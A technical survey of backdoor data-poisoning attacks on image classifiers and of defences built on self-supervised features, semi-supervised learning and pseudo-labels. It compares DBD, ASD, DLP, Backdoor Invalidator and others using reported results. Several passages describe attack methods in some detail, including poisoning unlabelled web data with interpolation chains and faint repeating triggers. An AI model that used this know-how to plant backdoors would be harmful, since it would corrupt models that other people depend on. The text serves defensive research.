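In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images have correct labels. The attacker takes images only from the target class, distorts them slightly so that a network has trouble recognising their content, and adds the trigger, which the network then relies on instead. Features learned without labels also scatter these images. Huang and colleagues suggest that, to a network, the distorted images resemble other classes.

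### The three stages of DBD

1. **Learn features without labels.** SimCLR trains on all the images for 100 passes.
2. **Train a classifier on the frozen features.** Only the final layer trains, for ten passes, using all the labels. The half of the images with the lowest loss keep their labels.
3. **Fine-tune with pseudo-labels.** The other half lose their labels, and MixMatch trains the whole network on both halves. On CIFAR-10 this takes 190 passes, and DBD selects the labelled half again after each one.

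The second stage uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels. Following the derivation by Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the loss with DBD's weights is

$$-0.1\log p + C(1-p)$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label and C is a positive constant. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which pulls hardest on the labels that fit worst. The second levels off at C, and its pull fades as p approaches zero. The classifier therefore makes less effort to fit an implausible label, and the loss on that label stays high.

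With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a random half of the images would contain about 1,250 poisoned ones. DBD's first selection contained 8 poisoned images for BadNets, 6 for Blend, which overlays a faint picture on each image, and 38 for WaNet, which warps the image slightly. Spectral Signatures, an older filter, discarded 15,000 images but left 1,186 BadNets images in the data. A network trained on the remaining images had an attack success rate of 99.99%.

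### What each stage contributes

Huang and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of DBD on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Version | BadNets | WaNet | Blend | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92 / 100 | 94.29 / 98.64 | 94.14 / 98.25 | 94.82 / 99.19 |
| Features learned with labels, rest of DBD unchanged | 93.66 / 100 | 81.91 / 98.40 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 90.70 / 98.50 |
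| Label-free features, ordinary cross-entropy | 82.25 / 5.20 | 80.29 / 9.48 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 82.08 / 5.87 |
| Label-free features, symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34 / 5.12 | 81.15 / 7.08 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 81.81 / 5.43 |
| Same, with the classifier tuned on the selected half | 78.94 / 4.02 | 78.51 / 5.87 | 78.78 / 3.70 | 77.44 / 1.44 |
| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 91.20 / 0.39 | 92.18 / 1.73 | 91.45 / 0.34 |

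Most of the protection against the backdoor comes from the label-free features. With BadNets, these features and the new loss cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5.12%, but clean accuracy falls by almost 13 points. Tuning the classifier on the selected half alone lowers accuracy by another three points. The last stage then raises it by 13.5 points, but nearly all of that gain only restores accuracy that the defence itself had lost.

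It also lowers the attack success rate to 0.96%, which may be due to ordinary classification errors rather than a remaining backdoor. A classifier with 92.41% accuracy misclassifies 7.59% of images. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.8% of images from other classes would be assigned to the attacker's class even without a trigger.

In DBD, pseudo-labelling is safe only after the label-free stage. When the features come from training with labels instead, the same last stage gives 93.66% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, probably because the network already recognises the trigger. Triggered images then have a low loss, so they keep the attacker's label, and the network assigns it again as a pseudo-label to any that lose it.

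The table does not show how much of the 13.5 points comes from pseudo-labels, because the last stage both adds them and unfreezes the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues did not test a version that trains the whole network on the selected half alone.

### Other data and an attacker who knows the defence

On a subset of ImageNet with 30 classes and about 39,000 training images, DBD kept the attack success rate below 0.4% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Clean accuracy was between 81% and 82%, about the same as without a defence. On photographs of 30 people's faces, accuracy fell by up to about two percentage points and the attack success rate stayed below 0.2%. DBD also prevented backdoors on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of the images poisoned. Replacing SimCLR with either of two other label-free methods made little difference.

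Keeping only 30% of the labels still gave fairly high accuracy. Huang and colleagues warn that keeping a very large share could leave in enough poisoned examples to recreate the backdoor.

The DBD paper also tests an attack designed specifically against DBD. The attacker has the whole clean data set, knows the network's architecture and trains a network on the data to extract features without using labels. The attacker then optimises a trigger, which may cover the entire image, so that triggered images lie close together in that network's feature space and far from the genuine classes. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without a defence and 1.02% of the time with DBD, where clean accuracy was 93.21%.

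This test covers only an attacker who optimises the trigger for one trained network, while the defender trains another from new random weights. Huang and colleagues think the attack failed because of this mismatch. A stronger attacker might optimise the trigger over many training runs, or choose poisoned images that make SimCLR itself learn the trigger.

Huang and colleagues exclude existing attacks on self-supervised learning because, they say, these require control over parts of training, such as the loss. But an attacker may need to control only the images. If many photographs of one class contain the same patch, the network could learn to associate the patch with that class without seeing a label. PatchSearch, the filter mentioned earlier, is designed to remove such images before label-free training. The later comparisons discussed below do not include an attack designed for self-supervised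 features, so they don't show how well DBD would withstand one.

### Finding the hard examples: ASD

The half of the data with the lowest loss is mostly easy images. An unusual photograph of a cat may have as high a loss as a triggered truck labelled "deer", so DBD removes both labels. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, try to tell unusual clean images from poisoned ones. Their method, ASD, starts from ten trusted images per class and treats all other images as unlabelled at first. It trains with MixMatch throughout, without a separate label-free stage.

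1. For 60 passes, ASD gradually adds labelled images to the trusted set, taking those with the lowest loss in each class.
2. For the next 30 passes, the trusted set contains the half of the whole data set with the lowest loss.
3. For the last 30 passes, ASD also looks for hard but correctly labelled images. It copies the network, trains the copy for one pass on all the labels, and measures how far each image's loss falls. The images whose loss falls least join the trusted set, and ASD discards the copy.

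The third step works because a trigger is easy to learn. Suppose the cat and the triggered truck both start with a loss of 4. After one pass, the truck's loss might be close to 0 while the cat's is still 3. ASD then keeps the cat's label and leaves the truck unlabelled. Without this step, accuracy was only about 80% in tests where most attacks poisoned 20% of the images.

ASD averaged 93.3% accuracy with an attack success rate of 1.1% over six attacks in Gao and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests. It took less than three hours, while DBD took almost 13.

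ASD depends on its trusted images but tolerates a few poisoned ones. It stopped the four attacks tested when up to three of the 100 trusted images were poisoned, but with four poisoned images, the Blend and clean-label attacks succeeded about 99% of the time. A defender without trusted CIFAR-10 images could use 100 ImageNet images instead, after some extra preparatory training. Accuracy then stayed above 92%, and attacks succeeded at most 3.5% of the time.

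ASD can also fail if the trusted set grows too quickly in the first step. When the set grew quickly, many poisoned images entered it, especially with WaNet and the clean-label attack.

### Correcting the pseudo-labels or unlearning the backdoor

ASD limits which labels the network uses early in training. Two other methods let a network learn the backdoor, then use what it has learned to counter the attack.

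Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, train two networks and measure how uncertain the first is about each image by the entropy of its prediction:

$$e = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. With ten classes, the entropy is about 0.08 if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally, and 2.3 if all ten get the same probability. Early in training, the network is already confident about triggered images but not about most others.

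The first network, the Victim, trains on all the data for one pass and then only on low-entropy images. It becomes a detector for the trigger. The second, the Beneficiary, trains on the remaining images. Zhu and colleagues blend parts of these images together to break up any triggers the Victim missed.

In the last stage, the Beneficiary assigns pseudo-labels to the suspect images. If it has learned some of the backdoor, it will assign triggered images to the attacker's class, and training on those pseudo-labels will strengthen the backdoor. The method therefore uses the Victim's predictions to reduce the weight of the attacker's class in the pseudo-labels. This correction is meant to have little effect on clean images.

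*DLP* (Ying and Wu, 2023) uses a single network and removes the backdoor before any pseudo-labelling. It first trains the network on all the labels, then treats the lowest-entropy images as poisoned and the highest-entropy images in each class as clean. It then trains the network to increase its loss on the supposedly poisoned images, so that the network unlearns the trigger. Finally, it fine-tunes the network on all the images, keeping labels only for those it treated as clean.

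An earlier method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, fine-tuned the network before removing the backdoor. The removal lowered accuracy, and no later stage restored it. DLP removes the backdoor first and then fine-tunes. Ying and Wu use semi-supervised fine-tuning because the filter can't find all the poisoned examples, and ordinary training on the remaining labels would plant the backdoor again. But the pseudo-labels still come from a network that once had the backdoor, so their safety depends on how completely that network has unlearned the trigger.

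DLP removes the backdoor before fine-tuning, while DBD prevents the network from learning it. Zhu and colleagues' method can start pseudo-labelling with a partly backdoored network because it corrects the pseudo-labels, but the correction requires the Victim to recognise the trigger.

### Whether the results held up

DBD's results hold up fairly well for the attacks and settings in the original paper, but much less well elsewhere. The evidence comes from researchers who were proposing rival defences and so had an interest in showing DBD's weaknesses.

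Gao and colleagues reran DBD on CIFAR-10 and got nearly the same results as the original paper for the four attacks both papers tested. They also tested IAB, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, and it succeeded 100% of the time. They attribute this to DBD's second stage, which trains the classifier on all the labels, including the poisoned ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same stage did little harm with other attacks. A classifier trained on frozen features can learn a trigger only if the features contain information about it, so label-free training probably still encodes IAB's triggers in the features.

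Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tested more attacks in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* and averaged the CIFAR-10 results over five runs. Their defence, ABCS, uses no pseudo-labels. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with average clean accuracy in the last row. V&B is the method of Zhu and colleagues.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | DBD | ASD | V&B | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
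| BadNets | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Blend | 7.3 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Clean-label | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| WaNet | 2.4 | 17.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| IAB | 99.8 | 2.3 | 13.9 | 1.2 |
| ISSBA | 10.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Low Frequency | 96.7 | 5.7 | 57.3 | 3.0 |
| Adaptive Blend | 6.1 | 34.8 | 96.0 | 5.7 |
| *Average clean accuracy* | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 94.4 |

DBD stopped six of the eight attacks, but the other two, IAB and Low Frequency, which uses a smooth pattern as its trigger, almost always succeeded. DBD did much better than V&B and ASD against Adaptive Blend, which shows only part of the overlay in each training image to make the poison harder to separate. Unlike DBD's first stage, V&B and ASD rely on how quickly a network learns the trigger from labels. ASD had the best average of the three, but it also had 100 trusted images that the others lacked.

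DBD did worse on traffic signs (GTSRB), where Blend and ISSBA succeeded more than 99% of the time and Adaptive Blend 80%. V&B did worse still, with an average attack success rate of 65%. The implementation also matters, since IAB succeeded against DBD only 0.3% of the time in this comparison but 100% of the time on the same data set in Gao and colleagues' tests.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, all seven attacks that Zhao and Wressnegger tried against DBD succeeded at least 96% of the time. Clean accuracy was about 51%, ten points lower than without a defence. Their 2025 paper shows that DBD selected the wrong images to trust. With 10% of the images poisoned, about 20% of the trusted half was poisoned for five of the six attacks. Nearly all the poison was therefore in that half, and a random selection would have been better.

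Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the difficulty of learning the genuine classes. Class size may also matter. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so a 10% poisoning rate adds 10,000 triggered images to the attacker's target class, where they far outnumber the genuine ones. On CIFAR-10, the same rate adds 5,000 triggered images to a class that already has about as many genuine ones.

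The 2025 paper also reports failures on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Blend succeeded 99.9% of the time, and 11.6% of the trusted half was poisoned, more than the 10% in the whole data set. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' finding that DBD works at rates up to 20%. The experiments used different target classes, and their implementations of the attack or the defence may also differ.

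DBD also needs a network large enough to learn good features without labels. With a much smaller network, it reached about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for undefended training.

DBD lowers accuracy even when the data isn't poisoned. In the 2026 comparison, its accuracy on clean data was 92.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. The figures were 93.4% and 98.4% on traffic signs, and 51.8% and 62.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. DBD also took 12 to 39 times as long, partly because these tests ran SimCLR for 1,000 passes, ten times as many as in Huang and colleagues' main experiments.

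### Whether the labels need filling in again

Pseudo-labels may add little if a defence can remove the poison precisely. HARVEY, the defence in Zhao and Wressnegger's 2025 paper, trains a network to learn the backdoor and very little else. It discards the images that this network fits easily and trains a new network on the rest. The next table compares ordinary training of the new network with MixMatch, which also uses the discarded images as unlabelled data. Each cell gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

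| Last step of HARVEY | BadNets | IAB | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.34 / 0.56 | 93.11 / 0.77 | 93.37 / 0.58 | 93.56 / 1.22 |
| MixMatch | 92.36 / 0.07 | 92.87 / 0.16 | 94.12 / 0.22 | 92.44 / 0.48 |

MixMatch slightly lowered the attack success rate, but it took six times as long and reduced accuracy in three of the four cases. HARVEY's filter was not reliable against every attack. In the 2026 comparison by the same researchers, Adaptive Blend defeated it 75% of the time on CIFAR-10.

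ABCS discards even more data, training on only about 55% of the CIFAR-10 images, yet its average accuracy is almost the same as without a defence. DBD keeps a similar share of the labels but selects the easiest images, whereas ABCS selects those the network remains uncertain about over many passes. The network learns more from these images, and few of them are poisoned because networks quickly become confident about triggers. A better selection might therefore have avoided some of the accuracy loss that DBD's pseudo-labels repair.

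DBD also doesn't suit developers who download a ready-made feature network to avoid training one themselves. *Secure Transfer Learning*, a 2025 paper on training with such networks, points out that DBD requires self-supervised training of the entire feature network. These developers would therefore have to train theirs again.

Some newer methods avoid a single split into trusted and suspect labels. ESTI, a 2025 defence described in *TimeGuard* (2026), splits the data repeatedly and trains a model to assign the suspected poison to a "trap" label. *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025) introduces VIBE, which treats every given label as possibly corrupted and alternates between inferring pseudo-labels for the images and training the classifier. Sabolić and colleagues report that VIBE outperformed earlier defences in all their tests, including one with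 1,000 classes and one with several attacks in the same data set.

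## When pseudo-labels pass the poison on

DBD learns features without labels so that the network that later assigns pseudo-labels has no backdoor. Without that precaution, self-training can pass an attack on instead of removing it, either because the network assigning the pseudo-labels already has a backdoor or because the attacker has planted images among the unlabelled data.

### A teacher with a backdoor

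Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, tested whether self-training can remove a backdoor without a filter for suspect images. They kept the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10's training images and treated the rest as unlabelled. A tenth of the labelled images had the attacker's label and a trigger, a 5 × 5 pixel patch in the lower right corner. The teacher, a network trained on the labelled images, had 81% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.

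The teacher then assigned pseudo-labels over four rounds. In each round, the network trained further on its most confident predictions for each class, using a larger share of the images than before, and became the next teacher. Finally, a new student network trained from scratch on the last set of pseudo-labels. Pal and colleagues never used the original labels during self-training, because training on them would have helped to plant the backdoor again.

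| Images that received pseudo-labels | Unlabelled images with the trigger | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled only | none | 80.06 | 0.81 |
| Unlabelled only | 10% | 72.22 | 100 |
| Labelled and unlabelled | none | 81.25 | 99.98 |
| Labelled and unlabelled | 10% | 76.45 | 99.98 |

In the first row, plain self-training did remove the backdoor. A backdoored teacher behaves normally on images without the trigger, so most of its pseudo-labels were correct. None of the student's training images contained the trigger, so the student could not learn to respond to it.

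In the other rows, some of the images had the trigger. The trigger led the teacher to give those images the attacker's class, and the student learned the same rule from them. In the third row, the only triggered images were the 1,000 from the labelled set, or 2% of the images that received pseudo-labels. Pal and colleagues had discarded the attacker's labels for these images, but the teacher assigned the same labels again.

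A defender could therefore use self-training to clean a backdoored model if they have a trusted source of unlabelled images, but they can't rely on it if they scrape those images from the same places as the labelled ones.

### Removing the trigger before labelling

As a remedy, Pal and colleagues alter each image before the teacher labels it. They compared about 30 alterations, whose effects varied widely, and chose one that crops the image to a random half, enlarges the crop and flips it upside down.

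The teacher labels the altered copy, but the student trains on the original image with the trigger. If the crop has removed the patch, the teacher labels the image from what remains. The student then gets triggered images with labels from many classes, so the trigger doesn't help it predict any one of them. If the patch is still recognisable after the alteration, the teacher assigns the attacker's class and the student learns the backdoor as before.

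The alteration also removes much of the picture. The teacher's accuracy on altered images was only about 20%, so Pal and colleagues altered the labelled images but not the unlabelled ones. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. The last three rows use all of CIFAR-10 as the labelled set and 500,000 other small images as the unlabelled set.

| Attack | Unlabelled images poisoned | Teacher | Plain self-training | With altered images |
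|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey patch | 10% | 81.65 / 100 | 75.32 / 100 | 70.45 / 75.02 |
| Colour patch | 10% | 81.45 / 100 | 76.45 / 99.98 | 70.42 / 50.90 |
| Grey patch | 1% | 81.65 / 100 | 80.85 / 100 | 73.37 / 2.40 |
| Colour patch | 1% | 81.45 / 100 | 80.48 / 100 | 71.49 / 4.98 |
| Clean-label | 25% of target class | 82.45 / 99.63 | 81.40 / 98.57 | 73.39 / 44.90 |
| Grey patch, larger set | 1% | 94.32 / 100 | 89.09 / 99.98 | 84.81 / 14.41 |
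| Colour patch, larger set | 1% | 94.70 / 100 | 90.19 / 100 | 84.19 / 14.33 |
| Clean-label, larger set | 5% of target class | 93.78 / 99.07 | 89.43 / 91.19 | 83.67 / 20.61 |

For the patch attacks, the number of triggered images in each set probably explains most of these differences. With 10% of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the teacher labels 4,000 triggered images with the patch in full view, while only 1,000 triggered images from the labelled set get mixed labels. With 1% poisoned, the teacher labels only 400 triggered images, 1,000 still get mixed labels, and the backdoor almost disappears. On the larger dataset, each group has about 5,000 triggered images, and the attack's success rate falls in between. The remedy therefore works only if the attacker has placed few images in the unlabelled set.

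It also lowers accuracy. The students scored 8 to 11 points below their teachers, although the extra unlabelled images should have helped. Plain self-training lost less accuracy but kept the backdoor.

In a further test, Pal and colleagues took the first round of pseudo-labels from SimCLR features instead of the backdoored teacher. They grouped the features into ten clusters and gave each cluster the most common label among its labelled images. Against the grey patch, this cut the attack success rate to 0.92%, with a clean accuracy of 71.95%. The idea is similar to DBD's, but they tested it against only one attack.

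### Steering pseudo-labels from the unlabelled set

An attacker can poison the model through the unlabelled data alone. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) considers a defender who carefully checks a small labelled set but scrapes unlabelled images from the web, where anyone can post them. The attacker wants the model to assign one particular image to a chosen wrong class.

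The attack works because pseudo-labels spread from labelled images to similar ones, and from those to others. In Carlini's attack, the attacker inserts a series of images that change gradually from a correctly labelled example of the chosen class into the target image, and the label then spreads along the series. In one run, the network recognised the start of the series after ten passes through the data, and the chosen label reached the target image at around the eightieth pass.

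The attacker exploits the cluster assumption by building a dense path between two clusters that should be separate. The training procedure cannot distinguish this path from a genuine cluster with an unusual shape.

An attack can succeed with very few poisoned images. Carlini ran eight attacks in each setting. With 0.1% of CIFAR-10's unlabelled images poisoned, about 50 images, seven of the eight succeeded against FixMatch. FixMatch assigns a pseudo-label when the network is confident about a lightly altered copy of an image, then trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. Across three data sets and three methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. Accuracy on other images did not change. An attacker who knew none of the labelled images had to poison more images, and succeeded about half the time with 1%.

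### Why better methods were easier to attack

Carlini also compared seven semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three newest and most accurate methods, but rarely against the four older ones, whose accuracy was about 60% at best. To test whether accuracy explained the difference, Carlini weakened the newer methods with a smaller network and less training. The attack again succeeded more often against the more accurate models.

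Carlini thinks better methods are more vulnerable because they extract more meaning from the unlabelled data. A method that can spread correct labels a long way from a few examples will also do so with the attacker's label. Carlini developed the attack mainly on the newer methods, and this might have exaggerated the pattern, but Carlini thinks that is unlikely because the attack is so simple.

Some changes improve accuracy without increasing the risk. Adding labels, for example, makes a model more accurate and leaves it fewer to predict. When Carlini raised the number of labels on CIFAR-10 from 40 to 4,000, the success rate of attacks on MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight. But seven in eight attacks on FixMatch succeeded with either number of labels.

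### Tracking how predictions change

Carlini's main defence records the network's prediction for every unlabelled image after each pass. Let Δ_t(u) be the change in the predicted probabilities for image u between pass t and pass t + 1. To estimate whether u influences another image v, the defender computes

$$\sum_t \left\lVert \Delta_t(u) - \Delta_{t+1}(v) \right\rVert^2$$

together with a similar term for the last predictions. A small total means that the predictions for v made the same changes as those for u, one pass later. For each image, the defender averages the five smallest totals.

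An ordinary image resembles many others and gets its pseudo-label from all of them together, so the model's predictions for it don't closely follow those for any one other image. The pseudo-label of an image in the attacker's series depends mostly on its neighbours in the series. In a typical run with FixMatch, clean images averaged about 0.02 on this measure, while every poisoned image scored below 0.0002.

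The measure separated poisoned from clean images perfectly whenever the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, the measure still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, so losing them would do little harm. The defender must then retrain without the flagged images, which doubles the training time. Carlini expects later attacks to defeat the defence.

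A simpler defence groups images by their pixels and removes the largest tight cluster. It also stopped the attack, but an attacker could avoid it by shifting or recolouring the images in the series.

### Backdoors planted by correct pseudo-labels

Carlini's attack affects one chosen image, whereas a backdoor affects any image with the trigger. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) first found in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* that existing backdoor attacks mostly fail when the attacker controls only unlabelled images. The network doesn't reliably assign the attacker's target class to triggered images from other classes. Small trigger patches also often disappear when training crops or covers part of an image, the effect Pal and colleagues relied on.

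Their own attack adds a faint repeating pattern across the whole of some images from the target class. The network correctly assigns these images to that class based on their content. It then trains on images that share both a class and a pattern, and the pattern is easier to learn than the content. In a FixMatch run, the attack success rate rose soon after the poisoned images received the target class as their pseudo-label.

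The pseudo-labels in this attack are correct, so a defender who checked them would find nothing wrong. The attack depends on their accuracy. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, it was weaker when it targeted either of two classes that the network recognised only 65% to 72% of the time.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested 18 combinations of data set and semi-supervised method, nearly all with 0.2% of the training data poisoned, which is 100 images on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 combinations, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 points. An attack that put a small patch on images from the target class never succeeded more than about 30% of the time.

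Existing defences gave little protection. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 88.1% of the time without a defence and 81.5% after fine-tuning on the clean labelled images. The best backdoor-removal defence still left a success rate of 64.0%. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for images whose loss falls unusually fast, had no effect (89.3%). Heavily altering images during training keeps the loss on poisoned images about as high as on clean ones. ASD and several other defences against backdoors in labelled data rely on similar signals, so they may not work in this setting either.

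### The tipping point

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, put a trigger in the corners of 500 CIFAR-10 images (1% of the training set) from the target class. They distorted these images by different amounts to vary how easily the network could recognise them.

When labels are fixed, distorting the poisoned images more helps the attacker, as in other clean-label attacks. Against ordinary supervised training, the average attack success rate was 32.9% without distortion and 82.6% with moderate distortion, and it kept rising with more. FixMatch was more vulnerable at both levels, at 73.7% and 93.6%, but the attack failed when the distortion was strong. The network then gave the poisoned images pseudo-labels from many classes and learned to ignore the trigger. Pal and colleagues' remedy aims for the same effect.

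In successful attacks, the success rate stayed low for much of the training and then rose sharply. Nearly all the poisoned images were then pseudo-labelled as the target class, including some that the network had confidently assigned to other classes. The network had learned enough of the trigger for it to influence the pseudo-labels. Self-training can reinforce a network's mistakes, and training on these pseudo-labels reinforced the mistake the attacker had chosen, which strengthened the backdoor further.

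Connor and Emanuele suggest removing images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly, but they did not test this. Such a filter might catch the distorted images that switch class at the tipping point. It would probably miss many of the undistorted images in Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack, because these can receive the target class just as clean images of that class do. Carlini's measure might do better, since the poisoned images share a pattern and their predictions may change together, but Carlini did not test it on backdoors.

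### Filter, obstruct and dilute

Other defences try to damage the trigger before training. One is UPure, which Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*. It splits each unlabelled image into coarse and fine detail, alters the finest detail and puts the image back together. A repeating pattern consists largely of fine detail, while most of what makes an object recognisable is coarse. The researchers report that UPure cut an attack's success rate from 99.78% to zero with only a slight loss of accuracy.

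*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar filter with two changes to training. The method, called Backdoor Invalidator, can be added to existing semi-supervised methods.

1. **Filter.** A Gaussian filter blurs every image slightly, which weakens fine patterns.
2. **Obstruct.** In the first stage of training, the unlabelled images get complementary labels, which name classes that an image does not belong to.
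3. **Dilute.** In the second stage, the method blends each confidently classified unlabelled image with a clean labelled one. The labelled image has at least half the weight, in both the picture and the label. Ordinary pseudo-labels return in this stage too.

The method draws complementary labels at random. Class j becomes one for image x with probability

$$(1 - g_j(x))\,\sigma$$

where g_j(x) is the probability that the network gives to class j, and σ is the share of unlabelled images for which its predictions on lightly and heavily altered copies agree. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network gives an image 60% for bird and 30% for horse. The image then gets the label "not horse" with probability 0.35 and "not bird" with probability 0.2. Early in training, σ is low and the method assigns few labels.

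A normal pseudo-label directly links the trigger to the target class. With complementary labels, the network would have to learn that the trigger rules out each of the other classes, which Wang and colleagues argue is much harder. In the second stage, the blending pairs the trigger with labels from every class, so it no longer predicts a single class.

The average success rate of strong attacks fell from 84.7% to 1.8%. The next table shows what each part contributed against Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack on FixMatch. Each cell gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent.

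| Parts used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 93.8 | 71.1 / 91.8 |
| Filter | 92.6 / 8.9 | 59.4 / 11.2 |
| Complementary labels | 86.4 / 1.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Blending | 93.9 / 26.7 | 70.4 / 53.8 |
| Filter and complementary labels | 84.1 / 0.4 | 51.3 / 0.3 |
| Filter and blending | 93.1 / 5.7 | 65.9 / 12.4 |
| All three | 93.4 / 2.5 | 65.4 / 3.2 |

Complementary labels give the strongest protection but reduce accuracy the most. Adding the blending to the other two parts recovers 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, but slightly raises the attack success rate. The attack barely affected clean accuracy, so these gains make up for losses caused by the defence itself. On CIFAR-100, the full method still scores almost six points below undefended FixMatch.

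It also loses accuracy when labels are scarce, which is when semi-supervised learning matters most. With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, it reached 78.1%, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues report about 90% for undefended FixMatch with the same number of labels. Heavy poisoning can also partly defeat it. On CIFAR-100, when the attacker put the pattern on 1% of the data set, as many images as the target class contains, the attack succeeded 21.3% of the time.

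UPure and the Gaussian filter both target fine patterns, so a smooth trigger, like the one in the Low Frequency attack that defeated DBD, would probably pass through them. Complementary labels and blending might still help because they don't depend on what the trigger looks like, but none of the five attacks Wang and colleagues tested used a smooth trigger.

### Which assumption fails, and what a certificate covers

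Pal and colleagues' backdoored teacher violates the assumption that the labelled data is clean. DPA's certificate covers this kind of attack if every partition has its own teacher and student, as the isolation condition requires.

However, the certificate would need an impractical number of partitions. The labelled set alone contained 1,000 altered images. Each counts as two changes, so the ensemble would need a margin of 2,000 and therefore at least 4,000 partitions, which would leave two or three labelled images in each.

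Carlini's attack and the backdoors in unlabelled data break a different assumption, that the defender can trust the unlabelled inputs. SS-DPA and ST-GPA both depend on this assumption, so their certificates against label flipping don't cover these attacks.

The isolation condition does allow the defender to reverse the arrangement in SS-DPA. The labelled set is clean in these attacks, so every base classifier could use all of it as trusted data, and the defender would instead split up the unlabelled images with the pixel-sum rule. Each inserted image would then affect only one vote, and each base classifier could run FixMatch or any other semi-supervised method on its own share, as long as training was deterministic.

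For CIFAR-10, the table gives the fewest partitions that could withstand each attack if all the votes agreed.

| Attack | Inserted images | Partitions needed | Unlabelled images per partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, 0.2% | 100 | 200 | 250 |
| Connor and Emanuele, 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 50 |

Carlini and the two backdoor studies did not test such an ensemble. Its base classifiers would probably be much less accurate than a single model trained with 50,000 unlabelled images, so the defence would lose much of the accuracy the unlabelled data was supposed to add.

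If the attacker can poison both sets, as in most of Pal and colleagues' tests, the base classifiers have no trusted data to share and only DPA's certificate remains. Backdoor Invalidator also assumes that the labelled images are clean. Wang and colleagues tried combining it with existing defences for the labelled set, but those defences usually had too few labels to find the poison.
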